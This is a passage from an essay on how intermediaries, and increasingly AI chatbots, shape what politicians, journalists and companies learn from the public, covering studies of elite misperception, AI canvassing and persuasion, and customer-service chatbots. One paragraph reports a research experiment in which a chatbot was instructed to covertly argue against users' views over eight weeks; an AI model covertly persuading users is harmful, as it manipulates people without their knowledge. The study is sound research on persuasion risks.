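Slum leaders and district presidents mostly handle particular requests, but a legislator deciding how to vote on gun laws needs a fair idea of what the whole district thinks. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked 1,803 candidates for US state legislatures in 2014, 685 of them already in office, to estimate what share of their district agreed with various policies. About a fifth of the candidates they approached took part. The researchers compared the answers with a national survey of 56,200 people.

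| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Error among Democrats (points) | Error among Republicans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Police may question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |
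| Employers may refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% | −3 | +13 |

The politicians' estimates rose and fell with real opinion from one district to the next, but the average estimate was too conservative on every policy. In districts evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician believed that opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. Faulty polling can't explain the whole pattern, because Democrats and Republicans running for the same seat gave different estimates of the same voters, so at least one side had to be wrong.

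Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians wrongly assume the people they hear from are typical of the people they represent. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House of Representatives. In a district with equal numbers of each, Republicans would be 58% of those making contact. The gap did not appear in surveys from 1980 to 1992, and the researchers expected it could shrink or reverse again.

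Party alone can't account for the largest errors. Suppose that 95% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans in an evenly divided district want background checks, so overall support is 85%. If 58% of the people who write in are Republicans, but the writers' views are typical of their parties, support among them is still about 83%. To estimate 48%, a politician would have to hear mainly from people whose views are unusual for their party. That is plausible for guns. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact elected officials, and those who belonged to the National Rifle Association nearly four times as likely.

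Legislators receive this correspondence through aides, who might be expected to correct for it. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. They got 101 replies, a response rate of 9.6%, and interviewed 18 of these aides in 2017. The aides' offices generally logged every call, email, letter and fax in a database, sorted the messages by issue, and counted how many people were for and against a bill. Staff reviewed the most common topics with the legislator at weekly meetings.

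The aides' estimates were still poor. Among those surveyed, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides with long experience in Congress were no more accurate than others, and in general, neither were those working for someone in a close race. More than 80% of the aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave.

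Of the six steps from fault to correction, these offices did well at recording and badly at recognising the pattern. A count of letters is an accurate record of who wrote, and it misleads only when someone treats it as a measure of public opinion. A faster or more complete count would mislead in the same way.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides tended to assume constituents shared their own views, and that this went with larger errors. Errors were also larger among aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on liberal, mass-membership groups, and smaller among aides in places with strong trade unions. But on most of these issues the public was more liberal than the aides thought, so contact with any liberal group would have moved their estimates in the right direction, whether or not the group knew anything about the district. The findings therefore don't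 establish that unions and similar groups are better brokers of public opinion than business associations. The researchers acknowledge that they could not easily separate a group's politics from its type of membership.

They also ran two experiments. In the first, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. They were more likely to think the letters reflected opinion in the district if the writers were employees of a large business than if they were ordinary constituents. The second tested whether campaign donors change aides' minds, which few aides would admit if asked directly. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy, and said only how many had done so. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their legislator's campaign. The first half gave an average of 2.84 and the second 3.30, which implies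 that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor. But there were so few respondents that the margin of error runs from roughly none of the aides to nearly all.

Research since then has given more support to the explanation that politicians assume the public shares their views. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found that politicians outside the United States also overestimate how conservative the public is. But a later study, which its researchers discuss in the Niskanen Center interview *Elites Misperceive the Public*, found less evidence of a general conservative bias and a large, persistent tendency for elites to believe that the public agrees with them. If that tendency is the main problem, hearing from a more representative set of people would help only if politicians were willing to believe them.

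### Going round the go-between

Governments have already tried to bypass unreliable intermediaries with much simpler technology than AI. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began a scheme that paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers, with local officials handing out the cheques. In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) tested whether monitoring by phone could make those officials more reliable. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned that the government would measure their performance by calling the farmers.

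The number of farmers who did not receive their money fell by 7.8%, according to *Using Cell Phones to Monitor the Delivery of Government Payments to Farmers*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. Payments also became more punctual, and the monitoring calls cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered.

This is a clear success for a designed substitute. Farmers didn't have to complain, find a broker or know whom to ring, so it was what the literature on congressional oversight calls a police patrol. It was cheap because the government knew exactly what it wanted to find out. A farmer with a different problem, such as a neighbour who had registered her land as his own, would have needed a caller willing to write that down and an office willing to read it. Telangana also kept its local officials and added a channel that bypassed them, so we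 can't tell from the experiment what would have happened without them.

A reform in Jharkhand, in eastern India, required people to prove their identity with a fingerprint or similar check before a ration shop would give them subsidised food. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar evaluated the reform in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), using a randomised experiment in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. The check did not, by itself, reduce the amount of food that went missing. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and it cut benefits by 10% for those who had not already registered an identity number with the scheme.

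The state later used the records from these checks to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Losses fell sharply, but so did the amount that households received. The government now had a log of completed transactions from every ration shop, which it could use to detect dealers who claimed more grain than they handed out. But it couldn't learn from the log why a household went home with nothing, which the dealer might have known.

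Yamini Aiyar, a scholar of Indian public policy, makes a broader objection in *Citizen vs Labharthi?* (2023). *Labharthi* is Hindi for "beneficiary". Aiyar argues that when the government pays money straight into bank accounts, it presents welfare as a gift from the leader at the top and removes the local officials and politicians with whom people used to argue about what the state owed them. In Aiyar's view, this turns citizens who made claims on the state into passive recipients.

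The slum research gives some reason to take Aiyar's argument seriously. Leaders there build followings through small favours, such as help with a ration card, and draw on them when they petition for a road or a sewer, which a bank transfer can't provide. If direct payments make the small favours unnecessary, fewer residents may know a leader when the whole settlement needs one. But residents who no longer have to please a broker to get their benefits may feel freer to criticise him and his party. Neither the Telangana nor the Jharkhand experiment was designed to count how many claims people made before and after, so Aiyar's argument is a reasonable but untested prediction.

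### What a poll leaves out

A good opinion poll would have corrected most of the errors in the table above, because it gives equal weight to people who never write letters and isn't distorted by a broker's career interests. As Broockman and Skovron note, earlier field experiments found that a single poll, or a few dozen calls from constituents, could change how legislators voted. Yet the politicians in their own survey who had taken more polls were not significantly more accurate. Legislators can also easily ignore information that nobody presses on them. When Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) invited 2,346 US legislators to consult an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards.

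A broker can press officials to act on a demand. When Jagdish petitioned them about the sewer line, they would probably see him again, and he could tell his neighbours how they had replied. His petition also raised a problem that no pollster would have thought to ask about. Even the survey of 56,200 Americans reached only about one adult in 4,400. At that rate, a poll of India would interview, on average, fewer than one resident of Saraswati.

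Brokers and polls are good at different things and serve different people. On a well-known issue such as gun control, the intermediaries in the American studies added little accurate information, and well-organised groups gained most from the errors. For a settled slum resident with a blocked drain, a broker may be the only person who can put the complaint in a form an official will accept. Neither brokers nor polls work well for a family that arrived last month without a ration card. Slum leaders would rather help someone better known, and a call centre working from a list of beneficiaries doesn't have the family's number.

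## What changes when AI stands between voters and politicians?

A chatbot could help a newly arrived family apply for a ration card at any hour, even if no slum leader would. Whether a politician learns that newcomers keep missing out depends on whom the chatbot has replaced and who holds the record of the conversation. AI can replace the canvasser who phones or visits voters for a campaign, the friend or journalist who explains politics, or the aide who reads a legislator's mail.

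| Who is replaced | What used to go up | What the AI system can record | Who can read the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvasser | Each voter's likely support, and some of the complaints heard on the doorstep | The whole conversation | The campaign or its supplier |
| Friend or journalist | Opinions and questions, through conversation, letters and news coverage | The whole conversation | The AI company |
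| Legislator's aide | A count of letters for and against, and the aide's impression of them | Every message and how the system sorted it | The legislator's office |

In each case the AI system can keep a fuller record than the person it replaces. But when a voter confides in a general-purpose chatbot, the record goes to a company that has no role in representing her.

### The canvasser

Campaigns usually ask canvassers to note how each voter is likely to vote. A voter's anger about a closed clinic may fit nowhere on the form, so the campaign hears of it only if the canvasser mentions it back at the office. In December 2023, Reuters reported on an early AI replacement, a phone caller named Ashley built by the company Civox. Ashley called Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress. A campaign that makes 10,000 calls this way could keep 10,000 transcripts, and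 complaints about the clinic would appear in some of them, but somebody would still have to search for them.

Voters also have to be willing to talk. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, ran the same experiment with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would be a person or a chatbot, and whether it would offer information or try to persuade them. The table gives the average effect of each change, in points on seven-point scales.

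| Outcome | Chatbot instead of person: US | Chatbot instead of person: UK | Persuasion instead of information: US | Persuasion instead of information: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
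| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

\* Not statistically significant.

People disliked the chatbot but were no less willing to talk to it. Willingness was already low, probably because few people want to discuss an issue they care about with the other side, whoever is calling. A campaign that tracked only how many voters took part would therefore miss the damage. People's intention to avoid future contact also rose. This matters most for the feedback politicians get from voters, because a voter who is tired of campaigns may also refuse to talk to the next human canvasser.

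The participants read a description and never spoke to a chatbot, so the experiment measured expectations. It also suggested that AI might be better than people at reaching those who avoid political conversations, a group canvassers seldom hear much from. In the UK, the more someone avoided these conversations, the greater their willingness to talk to a chatbot relative to a person. The US results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant.

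### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns may put up with some dislike if chatbots win votes cheaply. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

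The researchers advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms to find out what it costs to start a conversation. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing. If one conversation in 20 changes a vote, each changed vote costs $74. The cost per changed vote fell to $53 when they offered people a dollar to chat, and to $48 on Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money. But Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to change about 5,500 votes at that rate.

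The $100 figure is for YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, at 5 cents a view. It depends heavily on a guess about how much of an advertisement's effect in an experiment remains in ordinary life. The median estimate from 12 experts was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1%, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. If advertisements kept 14% of theirs, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledged that both assumptions could be wrong, so their figures don't establish which method is cheaper. They also left out the cost of canvassers.

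Chatbots have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On the same immigration policy, the first four raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. More persuasive chatbots would lower a campaign's cost per vote, although the campaign would still have to get voters to start a conversation.

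All these figures measure how campaigns influence voters, not what campaigns learn from them. Suppose a canvasser changes nobody's mind but reports back that the clinic's closure has turned a whole street against the party. Measured by cost per persuaded voter, her afternoon was a waste of money. The experimenters had transcripts of what participants told the chatbots, and in the 2026 study they developed a new way to analyse them, but they used it to find out which persuasive strategies worked.

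The conversations also became more one-sided. In the 2025 experiments, the median participant typed 89 to 99 words and the chatbot about 260 to 280, or about three words for each of the participant's. In the 2026 experiments, the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot typed 614 in one and 757 in the other, or about ten words for each of the participant's. This may be partly because the earlier chatbots were instructed to listen actively and keep up a back-and-forth. A campaign that wanted to hear from voters could give the same instructions, but one that judges its chatbot only by votes won has no reason to.

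### The friend or journalist who explains politics

Relatively few people get political information from chatbots so far. In October 2026, 8% of US adults were using them to find information about that year's elections, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people that Van Green reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of those users, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% were checking claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. That last group is about 3% of all US adults.

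The share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), though only 1% called AI their main source. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported that this use was not rising in the UK and the US.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT when he might have asked a friend or relative. He told it that he usually votes Republican but chooses a Democrat or third-party candidate when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. Both parties would have liked to know this. A cousin who heard it might have argued with him or repeated it to someone in the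 local party. The conversation stayed with OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, until he told a reporter about it.

Journalists may also learn less from their readers. The most common use of chatbots for news was to ask a follow-up question, which 42% of users mentioned. When readers ask a newspaper such a question, the editor learns what the article failed to explain and sometimes gets an idea for the next one. Editors can't see what readers ask a chatbot. But in the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4%, nearly half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the source.

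In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined what people ask chatbots, using 4.30 million conversations from three public collections gathered between 2023 and 2025. About 3.9% touched on politics, broadly defined to include courts, benefits and official forms. Of the political messages, 64.7% were requests for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for help with a document. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. In the largest collection, 4.8% of political conversations were about elections and 18.7% were about government services, the kind of problem that residents of Jaipur take to a slum leader.

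Zu calls chatbots civic intermediaries and suggests that they absorb requests that would otherwise have gone to search engines, agency websites, human helpers or nobody. The effect on feedback to the agency depends on which of these the chatbot replaces. When a claimant asks a chatbot instead of a caseworker, the agency loses information it would have received. If she would otherwise have asked nobody, the agency loses nothing, and she may even go on to complain once she understands the rules. The conversations don't show which kind of user is more common.

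In the largest collection of conversations, 3.3% were political, and the user took a position in 8.2% of those, or about 27 in every 10,000 conversations overall. At that rate, 100 million conversations would contain about 270,000 stated positions, nearly five times the number of people reached by the large American survey of voters' policy views. These positions would be a poor sample of public opinion, since nobody chose the users at random. Positions were much more common in the political conversations that users had chosen to share publicly, 27.8% of which contained one.

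*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also suggests that most policies seldom come up in conversations with chatbots. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot and instructed one version to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. They chose this topic because it connects to jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the people with that version had seen the topic mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the people with that version still hadn't seen the topic mentioned by the end of the eight weeks.

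Eight weeks of this covert arguing moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single openly persuasive conversation. This is reassuring about covert persuasion, but it also means that a company reading its users' ordinary conversations to learn what voters think would find very little about any one policy unless it prompted them to discuss it.

Passing these conversations on to politicians could also violate users' privacy. Someone who asks a chatbot about deportation or abortion law may do so because it seems more private than asking a neighbour. If the company sent politicians each user's views, it would be spying on its users. It could instead publish anonymous totals, such as a monthly count of questions about late benefit payments by region, but an official who saw the count would still have to decide that she was responsible for dealing with the late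 payments.

### The aide who reads the mail

AI can write letters to legislators, and it can read the letters they receive. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, tested AI-written letters in a field experiment. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails on six policy issues to more than 7,000 US state legislators, some written by the language model GPT-3 and the rest by people. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails less often, by under two percentage points on average. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so any gap would probably be smaller now.

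A reply from a legislator's office doesn't show that the office recorded the writer's opinion or that the legislator thought about it. But a person who struggles to write a formal letter can now use AI to send one that an office treats much like any other. A chatbot can write a petition, as a slum leader does, but it can't go back to the office the next week to ask what happened.

The same tools also help people who want to exaggerate their numbers. Suppose an office receives 200 letters for a bill and 100 against it, and a lobby group then uses AI to send 400 more against it, each worded differently. The count is now 500 to 200 against the bill, though opinion in the district hasn't changed. Aides could tell that identical form letters came from a campaign, but varied wording removes that clue.

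When AI reads constituents' messages for a politician, it replaces two kinds of work. The first is sorting and counting, which congressional offices already did well, so AI can do it faster without necessarily losing anything. The second is noticing what the categories don't cover. An aide who reads six letters about late veterans' payments may realise that they all come from the same town and phone the agency there. Software that files all six under "veterans" and produces a weekly total would hide the connection unless someone had asked it to look for such clusters.

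AI can also draft legislators' replies to constituents. In *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?*, Kreps and Jakesch (2023) found that people could respond well to replies that AI had drafted under human supervision, and better than to generic automatic ones, but that poor AI replies could damage trust in the legislator. Supervision also affects what the office learns from constituents, because an aide who checks a draft against the letter it answers has to read the letter. If the office lets the system reply by itself, a constituent may get a prompt and specific answer to a complaint that nobody in the office has seen.

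### Can anyone read off what the public wants?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that people form their political views as members of groups, through argument and compromise, while trying to get something done. They criticise much research on AI and democracy for assuming that people already have opinions, and that the task is to collect and summarise them or to bring a random sample of citizens together to reason their way to an agreement. A campaign that searched its transcripts and an office that looked for clusters in its mail would both learn a lot about what voters say, but Farrell and Han's argument implies that this is the wrong way to think about democracy.

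They take their idea of a public from the philosopher John Dewey. People who suffer from the same problem become a public only when they recognise it as shared and act on it together. That requires a lasting organisation in which members and leaders keep influencing each other. People who lose an argument stay because they expect to bargain again and perhaps win next time, and even an accurate summary of opinions gives them no such reason.

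Farrell and Han's main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota organisation that brings together churches, Islamic centres, rural groups and hundreds of childcare centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in ISAIAH were furious, while the Muslim coalition and some of the rural members supported the ruling. After long and difficult discussions the groups decided to stay together, and the following year they helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. An AI system that surveyed the members on the day of the ruling would have correctly reported that they disagreed, but it couldn't have reported their decision to stay together, which they made only after those discussions.

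This objection applies most strongly to the chatbot that replaces a friend. Ten thousand people might each ask it about the same late payment without learning about the others, so they would share a problem without forming a public. Neighbours who complain to one another, or to the same slum leader, quickly learn that others have the same problem. Farrell and Han have a similar worry about campaigns that use AI to send each group of voters its own message. Such a campaign may win, but its supporters will have little in common when a difficult decision divides them.

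The best reply is that most people don't have an organisation like ISAIAH. Farrell and Han accept that it is unusual and that many American political organisations have become hollow. They also describe the public that formed around the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, where doctors, patients and donor families took a decade to reach a compromise. A family that needs a ration card can't wait that long, and if no organisation speaks for it, an accurate count of families in its position is better than nothing. Such a count could even help to create a public, though it would do much less if it went only to officials. If a system detected that 300 customers had the same double charge and told them about each other, they could organise. Farrell and Han allow for something like this when they suggest that AI might help the members of a group find common ground.

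The people who take part in such a process may also be unrepresentative. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about organised discussions of public issues, with tasks done by either a human or an AI. When AI did the work, willingness to take part fell by 0.30 points from an average of about 4, and expectations of the discussion's quality fell by a similar amount. People were much more wary of AI summarising contributions, structuring arguments or combining opinions than of AI checking facts. Those first three tasks are the ones that convey participants' views to politicians.

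Participants were again reacting to a description, and people who have used such a system may like it more. The reluctance also varied with people's views of AI. Those who saw great benefits in AI were more willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, while those who saw great risks were less willing. If a government used AI to ask the public how to regulate AI, the people most worried about AI would be the most likely to stay away.

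## What happens to complaints when chatbots replace customer service staff?

Someone who distrusts AI can stay out of an online consultation, but a customer waiting for a refund may have to ask for it through the company's chatbot. Until recently, a member of staff would probably have answered. Researchers who study service work call customer service staff boundary spanners, because they work for an organisation but deal mostly with people outside it. They hear what customers are trying to do and where it goes wrong, and they often know enough about the company to guess which department caused the problem.

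### Why staff report some complaints and drop others

Wirtz, Kuan Tambyah and Mattila (2010), in *Organizational learning from customer feedback received by service employees*, studied what makes staff willing to pass on what customers tell them. They advise firms to build trust and a shared vision through open and frequent communication, reward staff who report feedback, and give them better training and reporting systems. Their advice particularly concerns negative feedback that managers use to evaluate performance and positive feedback that helps the firm understand its strengths.

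The first kind needs trust because reporting a complaint can hurt the worker who reports it. If a customer says she gave him the wrong advice and she passes that on, her manager may bring it up at her annual review. Praise carries no such risk, but a busy worker has little reason to write it down unless she cares how the firm does.

Recording what callers say also takes time. If a call-centre worker takes 50 calls a day and spends two minutes after each one writing a careful note, she has 100 fewer minutes for answering calls. A manager who judges her by the number of calls she answers discourages her from writing the notes.

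Wirtz and colleagues described this kind of reporting as important but under-researched, and their study as a first step. It examined how willing staff are to report, so we can't learn from it what share of the complaints they hear reaches someone who can fix the cause. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much a company loses when it replaces staff with chatbots.

### How a customer who gives up counts as a success

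Banks and other lenders introduced chatbots largely to reduce the cost of human staff, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. A company with that aim will want to know its chatbot's containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a person.

The system opens a session when a customer starts typing or talking, and closes it when she leaves or stays silent for too long. If it hasn't transferred her to a person by then, the session counts as contained, whether or not she got what she came for. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), by a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, describes a customer who gets a response, closes the chat and never asks for an agent, which the company's dashboard then counts as a success.

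Brinsa also quotes an anonymous comment sent to New York City's government. The commenter said they would rather sit in traffic for three hours, in a hot car without air conditioning, than return a call from the pharmacy. An AI phone system had kept them shouting for over four minutes before taking a message about a prescription. If the commenter had hung up after three minutes, the call would have counted as contained.

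An invented example shows how poorly the rate can reflect what customers experience. Suppose 1,000 customers contact the energy company's chatbot in one month because the company charged them twice, costing each of them $80. In one version, the chatbot shows a clear button for reaching a person. In the other, the company hides the button under several menus. The chatbot is equally good at arranging refunds in both.

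| | Clear button | Hidden button |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arranges the refund | 500 | 500 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 350 |
| Chatbot transfers the customer to staff | 400 | 150 |
| **Containment rate** | **60%** | **85%** |
| Staff arrange the refund (90% of transfers) | 360 | 135 |
| **Customers who get their money back** | **860** | **635** |

Hiding the button raises containment by 25 percentage points and leaves 225 more customers without a refund. If a call to staff costs $6, the company saves $1,500 on the 250 calls it avoids. Until somebody notices the missing refunds, it also keeps $18,000 that belongs to its customers.

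The hidden button also makes it less likely that someone will warn a manager. With 20 people on the phones, each gets an average of 20 calls about the double charge in the month if the button is clear, but only seven or eight, mixed in with other calls, if it is hidden. The remaining staff are still willing to warn a manager, but they have less evidence of a problem.

### Measures that tell help from surrender

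A company can learn what happened to contained customers by tracking them after the session ends. Suppose that of the 350 who gave up at the hidden button, 140 try the chatbot once more within the month and give up again, 35 cancel their contracts within three months, and 175 do neither.

Counting repeat contacts would find the 140 customers who tried again, if the company links both sessions to the same customer. If it only counts sessions, the second attempts make the chatbot look better by raising its containment rate from 85% to 87% (990 of 1,140 sessions). Counting cancellations would find another 35 customers, but neither measure would find the 175 who did nothing.

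Checking whether each customer received a refund would find all 350, but the company can only run this check if it knows it owes the refunds, and it may not have discovered the double charge yet. Repeat contacts and cancellations provide less information about each customer, but the company can monitor them without knowing what the fault is. It therefore needs both kinds of measure.

All of these measures also produce false alarms. A customer may come back about something else, or cancel because she is moving house. To account for this, a company can send a random one in 20 contacts straight to staff and compare the groups later. If customers who started with the chatbot cancel more often than those who started with a person, the chatbot is probably the reason, because they were assigned at random.

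### What surveys of customers found

The advisory firm Gartner surveyed 3,566 business and individual customers in February and March 2026. Its analyst Eric Keller explained the results to Gibson (2026), in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*. Although 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they needed help. Brinsa cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which 8% had done so. Chatbots improved greatly between the two surveys, but customers apparently did not use them more often. Some people may not have recognised an AI voice on the phone as a chatbot, which would make the 2026 figure too low.

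Keller's explanation is that past failures put people off. Only 27% of customers said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so a company whose chatbot fails a customer once may not hear their next complaint either. If the chatbot is the only way to reach the company, the other 73% have to use it reluctantly, find help elsewhere or keep quiet. Better chatbots should win some of them back. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) reports that people responded positively when a chatbot performed better, in online experiments where participants had money at stake. But Keller worries that customers who have already given up won't see the improvement.

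Gartner also found that customers were about three times more likely to have used an outside AI tool than the company's own chatbot when they last sought help. If both figures are on the same basis, about one customer in five used an outside tool. Someone who asks ChatGPT why her energy bill has doubled may get a good answer and write a better complaint. She may also conclude that the mistake was hers and pay, which leaves a record of the fault with the AI company but not with the energy company.

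A second poll needs more caution because the company behind it, Parloa, sells AI agents for customer service. Parloa benefits if people dislike their current chatbots and would welcome better ones, which is what the poll found. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*, reports that more than half of the 1,001 US adults polled had tried to get round a chatbot. Being misunderstood by a bot was the most frustrating part of customer service for 25.9%, slightly ahead of long waits at 22.8%. But 85% said they were likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

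More than half also said they would give up on an automated system within three minutes. How long people say they would wait is a poor guide to what they do, and those with an urgent problem may well stay longer. But if even a quarter of customers left that quickly, a slow and useless chatbot could have a respectable containment rate.

### Complaints that went somewhere else

Some customers who can't get through to a company complain about it elsewhere. The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). The total was about 1% lower than a year earlier, and nearly 27% concerned after-sales service. The association reported a notable increase in complaints about AI, including AI customer service, but China Daily gives no separate count, so the size of the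 increase is unclear.

A woman named Wang was locked out of her home with her family, including a six-month-old baby, when her smart door lock failed. She called the manufacturer's hotline but could speak only to an AI system. After about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith. A man named Zhou asked for a refund after buying the wrong regional version of a game, and automated replies sent him from one service account to another.

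The third case is different because the AI system itself made the mistake. It told a man named Gong that the price of a used car included the transfer fee, so he paid a deposit. When he came to complete the purchase, a salesperson asked him for another 1,000 yuan ($148). Gong found out about the mistake because a person still handled part of the sale and gave him a different answer. A company that also automated the salesperson's role might repeat the same error to every buyer without anyone contradicting it.

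These three people were unusually persistent in finding an outside body and explaining what had happened. The association can't hear from those who paid the locksmith and didn't complain to it. Li Ya, a lawyer, told China Daily that companies should judge AI service by how many problems they actually resolve, how smoothly they pass calls to staff and how quickly they settle disputes, not only by speed or automated resolution rates.

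Similar complaints have surfaced in the United States. In March 2026 the advocacy group Protect Borrowers (2026) wrote to the CFPB about Bilt, a credit card company that had moved to AI customer service. Its cardholders alleged "doom-loops", in which an automated system keeps returning a person to the same options. In October, New York City proposed a rule against such loops, citing research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to the group's *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Protect Borrowers campaigns for tighter regulation, so its cases show that the problem occurs but are a poor guide to how common it is. The city's consumer protection commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that companies had hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown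 down on AI customer service chatbots*. California has gone further and passed a law on reaching a person, which takes effect in January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

National complaint totals don't establish how widespread the problem is, because they can rise for reasons other than customers being unable to complain to companies directly. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for the increase. Credit repair firms can file complaints in bulk for their clients, and those complaints reveal little about whether a bank's chatbot works.

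The complainants' own accounts would help separate such cases, because a description of a chatbot loop reads quite differently from a template about a credit score. The CFPB used to publish these accounts, so outsiders could look for patterns in them. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau said in August 2026 it would stop, arguing that the accounts were one-sided. They are, as complaints usually are, but without them a journalist who can count complaints about a lender will find it much harder to discover that 40 people got stuck at the same menu.

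### Companies that changed their minds

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known company to retreat from automated service. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of its customer service chats, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

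Repeat enquiries are a better measure than containment, and by that measure Klarna's assistant looked good. But repeat enquiries fall both when customers get what they need and when they decide that asking again is pointless, and Klarna's figure fits either explanation. Klarna also produced the figure itself, and published it when it had a strong incentive to present the assistant as a success.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank withdrew the cuts in August and apologised. Management had been wrong about its own phone lines, and staff corrected it through a union that would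 have had fewer members at the bank if the cuts had gone ahead.

These two reversals, which made the news, show that large companies with plenty of data can misjudge for a year or more how well their automated service is working. But we can't tell from such cases how often replacement fails, because a company whose chatbot works well has no reason to rehire anyone.

### AI that helps staff and leaves them in place

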